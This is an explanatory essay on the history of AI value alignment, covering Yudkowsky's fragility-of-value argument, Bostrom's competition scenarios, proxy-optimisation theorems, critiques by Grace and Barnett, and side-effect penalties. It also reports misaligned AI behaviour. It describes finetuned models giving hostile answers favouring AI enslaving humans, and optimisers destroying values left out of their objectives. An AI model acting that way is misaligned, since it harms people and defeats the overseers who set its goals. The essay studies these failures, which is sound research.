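The meaning was interim because he expected a superintelligence to find the real one. Nobody could say what the real meaning would be, and in *Re: Socialism, Intelligence, and Posthumanity* (1999) he allowed that it might be "some kind of exotic knot of energy". He hoped, according to *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999), that it would include endless growth for every human being.

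In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) reasoned that true beliefs survive a growth in intelligence better than false ones do, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". On this view, a mind that keeps rewriting itself would drop any goal it could not justify, as it would drop a false belief about chemistry. He gave an 85 per cent chance that beyond some level of intelligence the justified goals were certain to win. He rated the possibility of superintelligences with arbitrary goals, including goals that humans had programmed, as "very slightly plausible".

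In the same essay, he called it "wishful thinking" to assume that the Singularity would tend to preserve existing structures. He argued that programmers usually patch old code because they lack the patience to start again, and that the more control and insight they have, the more of it they throw away. A superintelligence would not get bored, so it would have no reason to alter things when it could rebuild them. This is a good explanation of why many old things survive today, since replacing them takes a lot of effort. But even if rebuilding were easy, a superintelligence would still need a goal that a new thing served better than the old one.

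He thought humanity's fate depended mainly on whether superintelligences were short of resources and whether they valued people.

| Resources scarce? | Humans valued? | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Humans die |
| Yes | Yes | Humans stay human or become superintelligences, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part remains |
| No | Yes | Superintelligences upgrade humans by force, or let them live on as software until they outgrow it |
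| No | No | Humans probably get all the computing capacity they want, or are left alone |

*Cases from Yudkowsky's Singularity Analysis.*

He also gave a low probability to an "archive", in which people become superintelligences but their earlier selves keep running as separate programs. Others on the Extropians list debated whether a superintelligence would want company. In an exchange that Yudkowsky quoted in August 1999, the philosopher Max More argued that even ultraintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation. A poster called den Otter replied that a mind able to expand itself at will would never need peers.

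Since Yudkowsky already accepted that the ultimate good might require "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms", something other than fear of extinction had to change his mind. His case for going ahead anyway was a calculation, which Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let p be the probability that life has meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of any action a is

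EV(a) = p × V(a, if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The term for the case in which life has no meaning was zero, which left only the case in which it has meaning. Humans had failed to find that meaning, so by this reasoning they should build something that could. Anyone who objected that a superintelligence might kill everybody was, on this argument, claiming either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building it could not be wrong.

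*That Tiny Note of Discord* recounts that Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. These people presumably included Brian Atkins, who was funding his research institute. Yudkowsky thought this was a minor gap in his reasoning and tried to close it by specifying a fallback morality to build into the AI. To do this, he had to work out in detail how a machine could have a morality at all. By 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treated benevolence as something engineers would have to design.

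He eventually dropped the premise that an argument able to compel any mind would be the same thing as what people mean by "right". Without that premise, a superintelligence could discover every moral truth and not be motivated by any of them. Dropping it doesn't require denying that moral truths exist. Some philosophers still think that anyone who fully grasped a moral truth would be motivated by it, and if they are right about all possible minds, his early optimism could be partly justified.

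*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the moment when Yudkowsky gave up the old view. While writing a science-fiction story, he imagined a physical effect that forced particular outcomes without thinking about them. He saw that this device, natural selection and human intelligence all narrow the range of possible futures, and that such a process could be specified to steer towards any outcome. He then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run. Those computers could have been extremely intricate, so the growth claim would have held on some measures.

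A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become one as they modify themselves. Another commenter replied that even a program that switches endlessly between two states is maximising the amount of switching. That reply proves too little, because on such a loose definition every behaviour maximises something. Roko's objection therefore still applies to the claim that superintelligences must be single-minded optimisers, but it doesn't affect the weaker orthogonality thesis.

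Yudkowsky wrote these accounts years later and said he could hardly bear to reread his old work, so the details may be unreliable, but the 1998 essay confirms that he held the premise.

### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004) raises a similar worry, but the threat is ordinary competition rather than a badly designed mind. In his scenarios, competition removes what people care about even if most of the competitors start out caring about it.

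He begins with uploads, which are human minds running as software. A human family needs about two decades to raise a child, whereas an upload can copy itself as fast as it can pay for hardware, so natural selection could work very quickly among uploads. People can spend evenings on music and use contraception, even though neither maximizes reproduction, because selection works slowly on humans. Bostrom (2009) notes in a later essay that our reproductive instincts are not "fitness-maximizing" and that biological evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour.

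Next, some uploads begin to buy in skills that they used to exercise themselves. An upload that rents an arithmetic module for its accounts might later rent another to put its thoughts into words, and then one to manage its life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out to cheaper competitors. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only specialised modules trading with one another. If consciousness depends on the way a human brain ties its functions together, it could disappear during this process without anyone deciding to abolish it. The result would be a society that still produces new technology but has no conscious members, which Bostrom later called a Disneyland with no children.

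In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Humour, games, dancing, art and friendship were useful to our ancestors, or were by-products of traits that were. He sees no guarantee that they will be useful in future, when endless dull work might be the fittest way of life. He calls agents who value such activities "eudaemonic", after the Greek word for flourishing.

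A small difference in growth is enough for pure workers to overtake eudaemonic agents. Suppose everyone earns a 2 per cent return in each period, and eudaemonic agents spend half of their return on play while pure workers reinvest everything. If the eudaemonic agents start with 1,000 times as much wealth, the workers catch up after about 700 periods. After about 1,170 periods, the eudaemonic agents hold 1 per cent of the total wealth.

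They would also be about 110,000 times richer than when they began. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between having a shrinking share of a growing world and disappearing. A shrinking share might be tolerable if the majority respected the minority's property. But once growth reaches a limit on land or energy, a shrinking share means having less, and the majority would have both the means and a motive to take what remains.

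Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as signals of ability. A good joke is hard to fake, so it shows a capable mind, and employers or allies might keep rewarding it. He doubts this would be enough, since software minds might prove their abilities more easily by letting others inspect them. Signals can also take great effort to produce without being worth having.

Carl Shulman raises a more serious difficulty in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). Agents who care about happiness can expand as efficiently as those who don't if they put off pursuing it until later. In the example above, an agent who postpones its play grows at the full 2 per cent. Selection would then favour patience over indifference to art. This works only if the agent's values survive the wait and the competition eventually eases, but it shows that Bostrom's outcome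 is far from inevitable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects uploads to stay recognisably human for a long time because brains are hard to take apart and redesign. His uploads work most of their waking hours but still joke and fall in love. Nobody knows whether consciousness could disappear from a mind without making it less capable, so Bostrom can raise the empty economy as a possibility but cannot show that it is likely.

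### A single authority

To prevent either scenario, someone could try to stop agents without eudaemonic values from arising. Software can copy itself without errors, which rules out accidental mutations, but some uploads might still choose to change themselves for profit. Bostrom's alternative is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing agents that only work and subsidising the rest until agents that also play are no longer outcompeted.

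Either policy is expensive, so a country that adopts it grows more slowly than a rival that doesn't, and selection among countries undoes what the first achieved within its borders. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution over the long run. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making authority at the top, able to enforce its rules and prevent challenges to its position. That authority could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

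Bostrom also counts a set of shared global norms as a singleton, if they include effective enforcement. This definition is so broad that his conclusion says little more than that worldwide competition needs worldwide rules, which is easier to accept than a world government but gives less guidance. But an authority strong enough to hold back evolution could also make its own errors permanent. Bostrom acknowledged in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A singleton that misjudged which activities were worth protecting could subsidise the wrong ones for a very long time, and competition would no longer correct it.

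Yudkowsky faced a version of the same objection. Late in 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he denied that plans for a benevolent superintelligence amounted to declaring "total war" on the rest of humanity. He pictured one that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like a law of nature and vanish when nobody needed it. People would go on steering their own lives, so human culture would be preserved as a living culture that they still directed. He added that this was only his own guess, and that he was not allowed to program it in directly.

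Moravec had expected humanity's machine successors to remember humans because it would be to their advantage. Twenty years later, Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that someone would have to secure the survival of what matters in advance, Bostrom through institutions and Yudkowsky through the design of the first superintelligence. Both plans depended on specifying what was worth keeping, and Yudkowsky would soon argue that even a small omission could ruin the result.

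## Since 2009: the argument that value is fragile

In January 2009 Yudkowsky stated his new position in *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human values reliably and in detail. He said the claim drew on about three quarters of what he had posted on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Robin Hanson. The post mostly gives the conclusion and a few examples, so the steps of the argument below are a reconstruction.

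1. Human values have many parts, and no short rule generates them all.
2. Some parts are essential. A future that lacks just one of these is worth almost nothing, however well it serves the rest.
3. Human brains have these parts because of a particular evolutionary history, so other minds will not acquire them just by being intelligent.
4. Valuable things appear only where a goal system that values them acts to bring them about.
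5. Therefore, if the goal systems that shape the future do not inherit human values in detail, the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

The fourth premise is false if taken literally. Natural selection has no values, yet it produced people and birdsong, and Yudkowsky himself writes of the "morally miraculous stupidity of evolution". The premise is more plausible for strong optimisers, because selection is slow and wasteful enough to leave room for animals that play, whereas a superintelligence with a use for every atom would leave little room for anything outside its goals. So the argument also assumes that a strong optimiser will control the future.

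Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand, so his conclusion doesn't require the future to resemble the present. He disagrees with people who expect such a galaxy to arise by itself. Anyone who prefers it to a galaxy of paperclips is applying a standard, and he thinks that standard exists only in human brains.

### A mind that never gets bored

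Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that has almost every human value but does not dislike repetition. It finds the experience that scores highest on its values and replays it until the end of time, because each repetition is worth as much to it as the first.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large the loss could be. If there is room for 1,000 experiences and the best possible one is worth 100, the mind without boredom would value 1,000 repeats of it at 100,000, and any variety would lower the total. If humans valued each repeat half as much as the one before, the same future would be worth about 200 to them, while 1,000 different experiences worth between 50 and 100 each would come to about 75,000. The repetitive future would have less than 0.3 per cent of that value, and the percentage falls as the room for experiences grows. But if every repeat kept 90 per cent of the value of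 the first experience, the repetitive future would be better. The result therefore depends on how much people would mind repetition on a scale nobody has experienced.

Yudkowsky gives two more cases. In one, a mind values the feeling of discovery or love but not actual discoveries or actual lovers, so it only gives itself the feelings. In the other, an agent makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, which resembles Bostrom's Disneyland with no children. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible. He also says that losing some other parts of human value would do less damage.

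In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky answers the objection that any intelligent agent would need boredom because it has to divide its time between using the best option it knows and looking for a better one. He replies that boredom is one way of exploring, and that an ideal agent could explore without it. Evolution may have given us boredom to make us explore, but we now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, much as people enjoy sex while using contraception. Evolved aliens may or may not have developed something similar.

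A result from statistics supports him in a simple setting. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options whose average payoffs are unknown but never change. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that, under a good strategy, the number of times the agent tries inferior options grows only with the logarithm of the total number of choices, T. If that number is 100 × ln T, the agent tries inferior options about 1,400 times in its first million choices but only about 2,800 times in its first trillion, and nearly all its other choices go to a single option.

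The real universe offers far more to explore than a fixed set of options. In a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a commenter objected that efficient optimisers do show boredom while much remains unexplored, and that learning how to expand through a galaxy would take a very long time because the experiments would be so large. Someone asked whether that was like saying that an optimiser experiences hunger if it has to eat. That is a fair point about motive, but it doesn't settle what the world would look like, since a mind that explores for a billion years will make many discoveries whatever its reasons. But those discoveries would serve its goal, such as better ways to make paperclips, and it would stop exploring when doing so no longer helped.

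The same applies to curiosity. An agent that wants anything has a reason to learn what helps it get that thing, but that doesn't give it a reason to study old songs. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed building machines with a drive to find patterns for the sake of finding them, but that drive is a design choice and doesn't come automatically with intelligence.

*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a short version of the 2011 paper published the same year, answers two common reactions to the problem of making superintelligence go well. Some people propose a simple design that they think will suffice, and others say that constraining a superintelligence is undesirable or unnecessary. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed a simple design in which machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then work to increase it.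 Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine might fill space with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, which could satisfy a recogniser trained on photographs. He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and then refine them by reflection. This recommendation matters for the later dispute about machine learning.

### Complex values and complex worlds

Complexity of value is the claim that human values have no short description. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom, adventure, and novelty. The entry argues that nobody could encode this list in a page of computer code, because a term like "friendship" has no short definition that separates the real thing from a worthless imitation. It concedes that nobody can establish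 this without first settling what makes a value claim correct.

Human values could easily be too complex for a programmer to write down and still fit into a language model many times over. The human genome has about three billion letters and fits in roughly 750 megabytes, which limits how detailed our inborn values can be, although culture and experience add a lot. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

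Complex values don't imply that a complex world is good. A planet covered in intricate, unconscious machinery might have enormous functional information for making paperclips, yet contain nothing on Frankena's list. A commenter on *Complexity based moral values* compares complexity in morality to consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent, but people who force their beliefs to be consistent may change a true one to fit a false one. Similarly, people value many complex things, but not because they are complex.

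Complex values can produce a simple world. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), the writer Wei Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter in a state of constant bliss. As long as the alien can't do this, he behaves much like anyone else. If he passes his values to a superintelligence, it creates a very uniform universe, although his values are at least as complex as ours. Dai adds that simple values needn't produce simple outcomes either. A machine whose only goal was to prove as many theorems as possible might produce an endless variety of proofs.

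### What happens to a variable that the objective omits

In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained why it is dangerous to leave things out of an objective. If a system optimises a function of many variables, and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because it will change them whenever doing so improves the objective even slightly. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

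Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a mathematical version of this point. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a human's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

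Their first result is that if the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

This may do little harm if the minimum isn't very bad. The main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. One condition is that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of possible states at least as good as u is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds and the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough, optimizing any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions will eventually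 bring utility down to u or below. If the condition fails, this is no longer guaranteed, because for some proxy the robot can keep utility from staying low.

An example with two attributes satisfies the condition. An AI manages 100 square kilometres of a valley, divided between workshops (W) and woodland (F). Each doubling of the area of either adds one unit to what people get from it, so

U = log₂ W + log₂ F, with W + F ≤ 100

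The two logarithms are the attributes. The valley begins with 10 square kilometres of workshops and 90 of woodland, and the AI's objective includes only log₂ W.

| Workshops (km²) | Woodland (km²) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.32 | 9.81 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.64 | 11.29 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.49 | 9.81 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 6.64 | −6.64 |

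*An illustration with made-up quantities. The zero point of utility has no special meaning.*

The proxy and the true utility rise together until the land is evenly split, so early results would look good. After that, the AI gives up large amounts of what people want for tiny gains in the proxy. In the last step, the proxy rises by less than 0.0002, while true utility falls by more than 6. A larger valley wouldn't save the woodland, because the AI would convert the extra land as well. A law protecting one square kilometre of woodland would do better, because it would keep true utility from ending below 6.63.

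The theorem depends on some strong assumptions. More of every mentioned attribute must always raise the proxy, so the theorem doesn't cover an objective such as "build 50 square kilometres of workshops and stop". The cost function also implies that keeping anything unmentioned always uses up resources that could have raised the proxy. This rules out woodland that saves at least as many resources as it uses, for instance by keeping the workshops' water clean. The theorem doesn't show whether keeping real forests and cultures would use up more of a superintelligence's resources than it saved.

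Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the human never revises the objective, and they show that revising it can help. At the start of the example, an extra square kilometre does nine times as much good as workshops than as woodland, so an objective that includes only workshops is a reasonable choice. Once the land is evenly split, the human should change the objective. They prove that if the objective always includes the attributes people currently care about most, relative to the resources those attributes use, then small enough gains on that objective also increase true utility. The proof assumes that the robot never wastes resources. If the robot might lower attributes left out of the objective for no real gain, the human can guarantee no loss only by turning it off immediately.

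### When a good guide stops being one

The valley is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished several ways this happens. The most relevant to value fragility is extremal Goodhart, in which a measure tracks the real goal in ordinary cases but fails in extreme ones. For example, sweetness was a fairly good sign of nourishing food when the sweetest things available were fruit and honey, but someone looking for the sweetest substance a chemist can make would find an artificial sweetener with no food value.

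In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses extremal Goodhart to argue more generally that value is fragile. Suppose a slightly wrong set of values agrees well with the right one in the situations people normally meet. A superintelligence searches a far larger space, in which the agreement may break down. If it does, the fact that a future scores as high as possible on the wrong values is no evidence about its score on the right ones. We should then expect it to be about as good as a future picked at random, and most arrangements of matter are dull. Carlsmith calls this the closest thing to a formal argument he has seen, but says it isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

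A few lines of algebra show how much depends on that. Let U be the right values and V the slightly wrong ones, and suppose they never differ by more than ε for any possible future. Let a be the future that is best by U, and b the one that is best by V. Then

U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

If V differs from true value by at most ε in every case, a superintelligence that maximises V loses at most 2ε of true value, however intelligent it is. Value is fragile only if the error is small in the cases people can check and large in some case that the superintelligence can reach but people can't check.

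Experiments with language models have found errors of this kind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on misspecified objectives, cites work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) on what happens as a system optimises a proxy harder. They took one model as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. When they did this by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest imitation score, the true score roughly followed

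score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the imitation. The true score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger imitations and more training data reduced the problem. The true standard in the experiment was also a model, so the result is evidence about how proxies fail, not a measurement of human values.

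### Maybe value isn't fragile

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value doesn't survive removing a whole component, which implies little about smaller errors. She compares values to faces. A drawing without a nose doesn't look like a normal human face, but a machine trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a programmer listing human values from memory might leave out boredom.

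The valley example supports her up to a point, since moderate errors in the AI's objective reduce true utility only slightly and large losses come from almost ignoring woodland. If the objective gives woodland half the weight it should have, the valley ends with a true utility of 11.12, compared with the best possible 11.29. A tenth of the right weight gives 9.69, slightly less than the valley had at the start, and a hundredth gives 6.62. Only a weight of zero removes the lower limit on true utility.

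Grace also says that she can't describe a small difference in values that would be catastrophic. She considers an AI with a slightly different idea of justice, or one that values satisfaction a little too much compared with joy, and neither seems to her an obvious disaster. She also gives an example that would satisfy the retention claim quite well, an AI that notices how little people change things, concludes that they want everything kept as it is, and crushes every attempt at improvement.

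Her critics reply that producing typical faces is a different task from finding the most face-like image possible. A commenter on her earlier post *But exactly how complex and fragile?* expected any maximiser to find and exploit "bugs" in its own model of human morality. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune demonstrated a similar problem in image recognition in 2015. They searched for images that a neural network would classify confidently, and some of the results looked like static or wallpaper to people, although the network was more than 99 per cent sure that they showed familiar objects. The network recognised ordinary photographs very well but made large errors on images the search found.

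So the disagreement is partly about whether future AIs will be maximisers. Grace thinks many won't be. A system can pursue a goal in familiar ways without searching for strange new ones, and customers may prefer such systems if maximisers keep producing nasty surprises. A system that imitates what a decent person would do stays close to the cases it learned from, where its model of value is most reliable. This is a good reason to doubt that every advanced AI would ruin the future, but it is less reassuring in a world with many developers, some of whom might build a maximiser anyway.

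Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already judge the outcomes of everyday actions about as well as most people, which suggested that specifying human values for a machine was easier than early writers on the subject had expected. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. The two claims are compatible. Barnett was right that language models can learn detailed knowledge of human values from text, which removes one reason for pessimism. That result also fits the 2011 paper's recommendation that machines should learn values instead of having programmers write them out.

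Learning what people value is still different from being motivated by it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rest their case mainly on this difference, arguing that training an AI to behave well doesn't determine what it will want once it has new options. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives some evidence that good behaviour can be easy to undo. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, and some of these answers favoured AI enslaving humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. The retrained model could presumably still predict that most people would object. The experiment doesn't show that a model's values will change without such training.

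### Whose values are close enough?

Carlsmith points out that the argument from extremal Goodhart applies to anyone's values. In its general form, it holds that when two value systems differ slightly, a future optimised intensely for one will be poor by the standards of the other. Since people's values also differ, the problem may not be confined to machines.

Some of Carlsmith's friends, for example, think that repeating a perfect experience forever would be fine, or that life in a machine that supplied good experiences would lack nothing important. Yudkowsky's examples imply that these friends' ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, on most questions about charity and cruelty. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians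 would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares such moral views to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but further on one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

Someone who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would trust nobody else with the future, and wouldn't even trust themselves after reading a moving book, since it might change their values a little. Carlsmith says the argument pushes in this direction, but he doesn't endorse it. He thinks many people would do far better than paperclips if they controlled the future. But anyone who agrees has to explain why differences between human values are tolerable when an AI's differences are fatal. One answer is that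 people would converge if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

In a related objection that Carlsmith discusses, Hanson argues that our descendants' values will probably drift far from ours even without AI, so it is odd to treat foreign values as a catastrophe only when machines hold them. Grace argues, more hopefully, that human values cover a region rather than a single point, so an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to some other human. Neither argument removes the danger from an AI whose values fall far outside that region, and Hanson's could equally be a reason to worry more about human drift.

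Yudkowsky probably meant the phrase "human morals and metamorals" to allow for some of this, since metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals. In the discussion headed *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter noted that people like some of their evolved values at the expense of others, and that most readers there would gladly drop the tendency to need an enemy to fear and hate. An AI that inherited every human value unchanged would inherit that tendency too. "Inheritance" must therefore mean keeping the right parts and improving the rest, which leaves open who decides which parts are right.

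### Adding values or multiplying them

Whether the loss of one component of value is fatal depends on how the components combine. Dai suggests that most human desires would be easy to satisfy with a galaxy's resources, and that perhaps only a few keep scaling as resources grow. If values add together, those few will account for nearly all of the total. Suppose 99 values each need one unit of resources to satisfy completely and are then worth 1, while a hundredth value yields 0.001 for every unit used on it. With a billion units, the maximum total is about 1,000,099. A superintelligence that cared only about the hundredth value would reach 1,000,000, or 99.99 per cent of the maximum, in a universe without friendship, music or anything else among the other 99.

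This would make the design problem much easier, because programmers would need to get only a few values right. Dai was unsure whether human values have this structure. He also noted that the shortcut fails if a value that doesn't scale multiplies one that does. If happiness is worth nothing without friendship, for example, leaving out friendship loses everything. Many people would take the numbers above as evidence that adding values together is a mistake.

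Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider the multiplicative case in *No Easy Eutopia*. They write for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. By "eutopia" they mean a future close to the best that is feasible. They distinguish our chance of surviving, meaning avoiding a future of almost no value this century, from the expected value of the future if we survive. They think our chance of surviving is closer to its maximum than that expected value is, so there may be more to gain from improving the futures in which we survive.

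*No Easy Eutopia* proposes treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the last has an average score of 0.91 but a value of only 0.1. A future that scores 0.9 on all ten has a value of about 0.35. Great futures are therefore rare even among those that do well on most factors. A rich and free society might lose most of its potential value by mistreating animals or digital minds without noticing.

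Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and fussy if it doesn't. They find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible easygoing view, whether or not the view puts an upper limit on value. This extends the fragility argument to futures that humans control, without any misaligned AI. But most of their case concerns how far a future falls short of the best one, not whether it is bad. According to a contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best achievable value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve no more than that fraction.

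Yudkowsky's original claim was much stronger, since he expected a future whose loss nobody would mourn. The evidence for this is good in the case of an unconscious maximiser that leaves out something essential, and weak in the case of an AI that has learned something close to the whole of human values and doesn't push them to extremes. No one yet knows which case better describes the systems that will matter most.

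### Kinds of thing and particular things

Fragility is about whether the future will contain certain kinds of things, such as conscious experience, friendship and novelty. It is separate from retention, which is about whether particular things that already exist will survive, such as one forest, one language, or the people now alive. The future could contain the kinds without the particular things, or the reverse.

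Machines that inherited human values in detail could build an excellent civilisation even if they had lost every song and record we made. Yudkowsky's argument implies that those values would have to survive in some form, because without them nothing would steer the machines towards anything worth having.

Conversely, suppose an AI keeps the Earth exactly as it is, including every dialect and species, and turns every other planet it can reach into paperclips. Everything on Earth would be retained, and much of it is worth having. But nearly everything of value that the rest of the universe could have held would be lost, along with every improvement people might have made on Earth.

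The two may be linked if human values include an attachment to particular things. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something better could replace it. If people value things in this way, an AI with all our values would have some reason to keep our forests and songs. But our other values could outweigh that reason, as they sometimes have when people flooded old villages they loved to build a reservoir.

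## 2016 to the present: teaching machines to leave existing things intact

An engineer can't list everything an AI should preserve, because the list would have to include every dialect, hedgerow and family photograph. Researchers have looked instead for a general way to make a machine leave alone whatever its task doesn't require it to change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the standard example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If its designers reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

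The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the stated goal neither required nor ruled out. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might still short out a socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of things may reflect what people want. They also noted that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one solution might work for many tasks.

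### Choosing a baseline

One approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the world from the reward for the task. At each step, the agent then receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designers compare the outcome with. The function d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing.

The obvious baseline for measuring an agent's side effects is the state of the world when it starts work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent's task was to reach a certain square, which it could do just as quickly without touching the food. But under two of the three penalties they tried, it took the dish off the belt,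 because it would have been penalized for the irreversible change when the customer ate the sushi.

A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

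The third option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue at most once, so it gains nothing by undoing it. This version avoided both problems in the experiments, although the designers also had to simulate the delayed effects of each action. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

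### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure of damage is whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It has the flaw that breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one, since neither is reversible. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

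Here |S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a room has six squares in two rows of three. The robot starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and the vase stands between them. The robot breaks the vase if it enters that square. A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The robot can be in five squares while the vase is intact and in six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. At the start the robot can reach all 11, but after breaking the vase it can reach only six, so d is 5/11. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 point per move, and incurs the penalty once, when it breaks the vase.

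| Route | Moves | Score without penalty | States lost | Score with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the vase | 2 | 48 | 5 of 11 | 43.5 |
| Round the vase | 4 | 46 | 0 | 46 |

*A made-up example using the relative reachability formula.*

Any β above 4.4 makes the robot go round. The penalty discourages irreversible changes without banning them, because some tasks require them. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, so β must be low enough for the reward to exceed the penalty for breaking them.

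Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals in place of states. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The designers divide the penalty by the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing) over all goals i, multiply the result by a constant λ and subtract that from the task reward.

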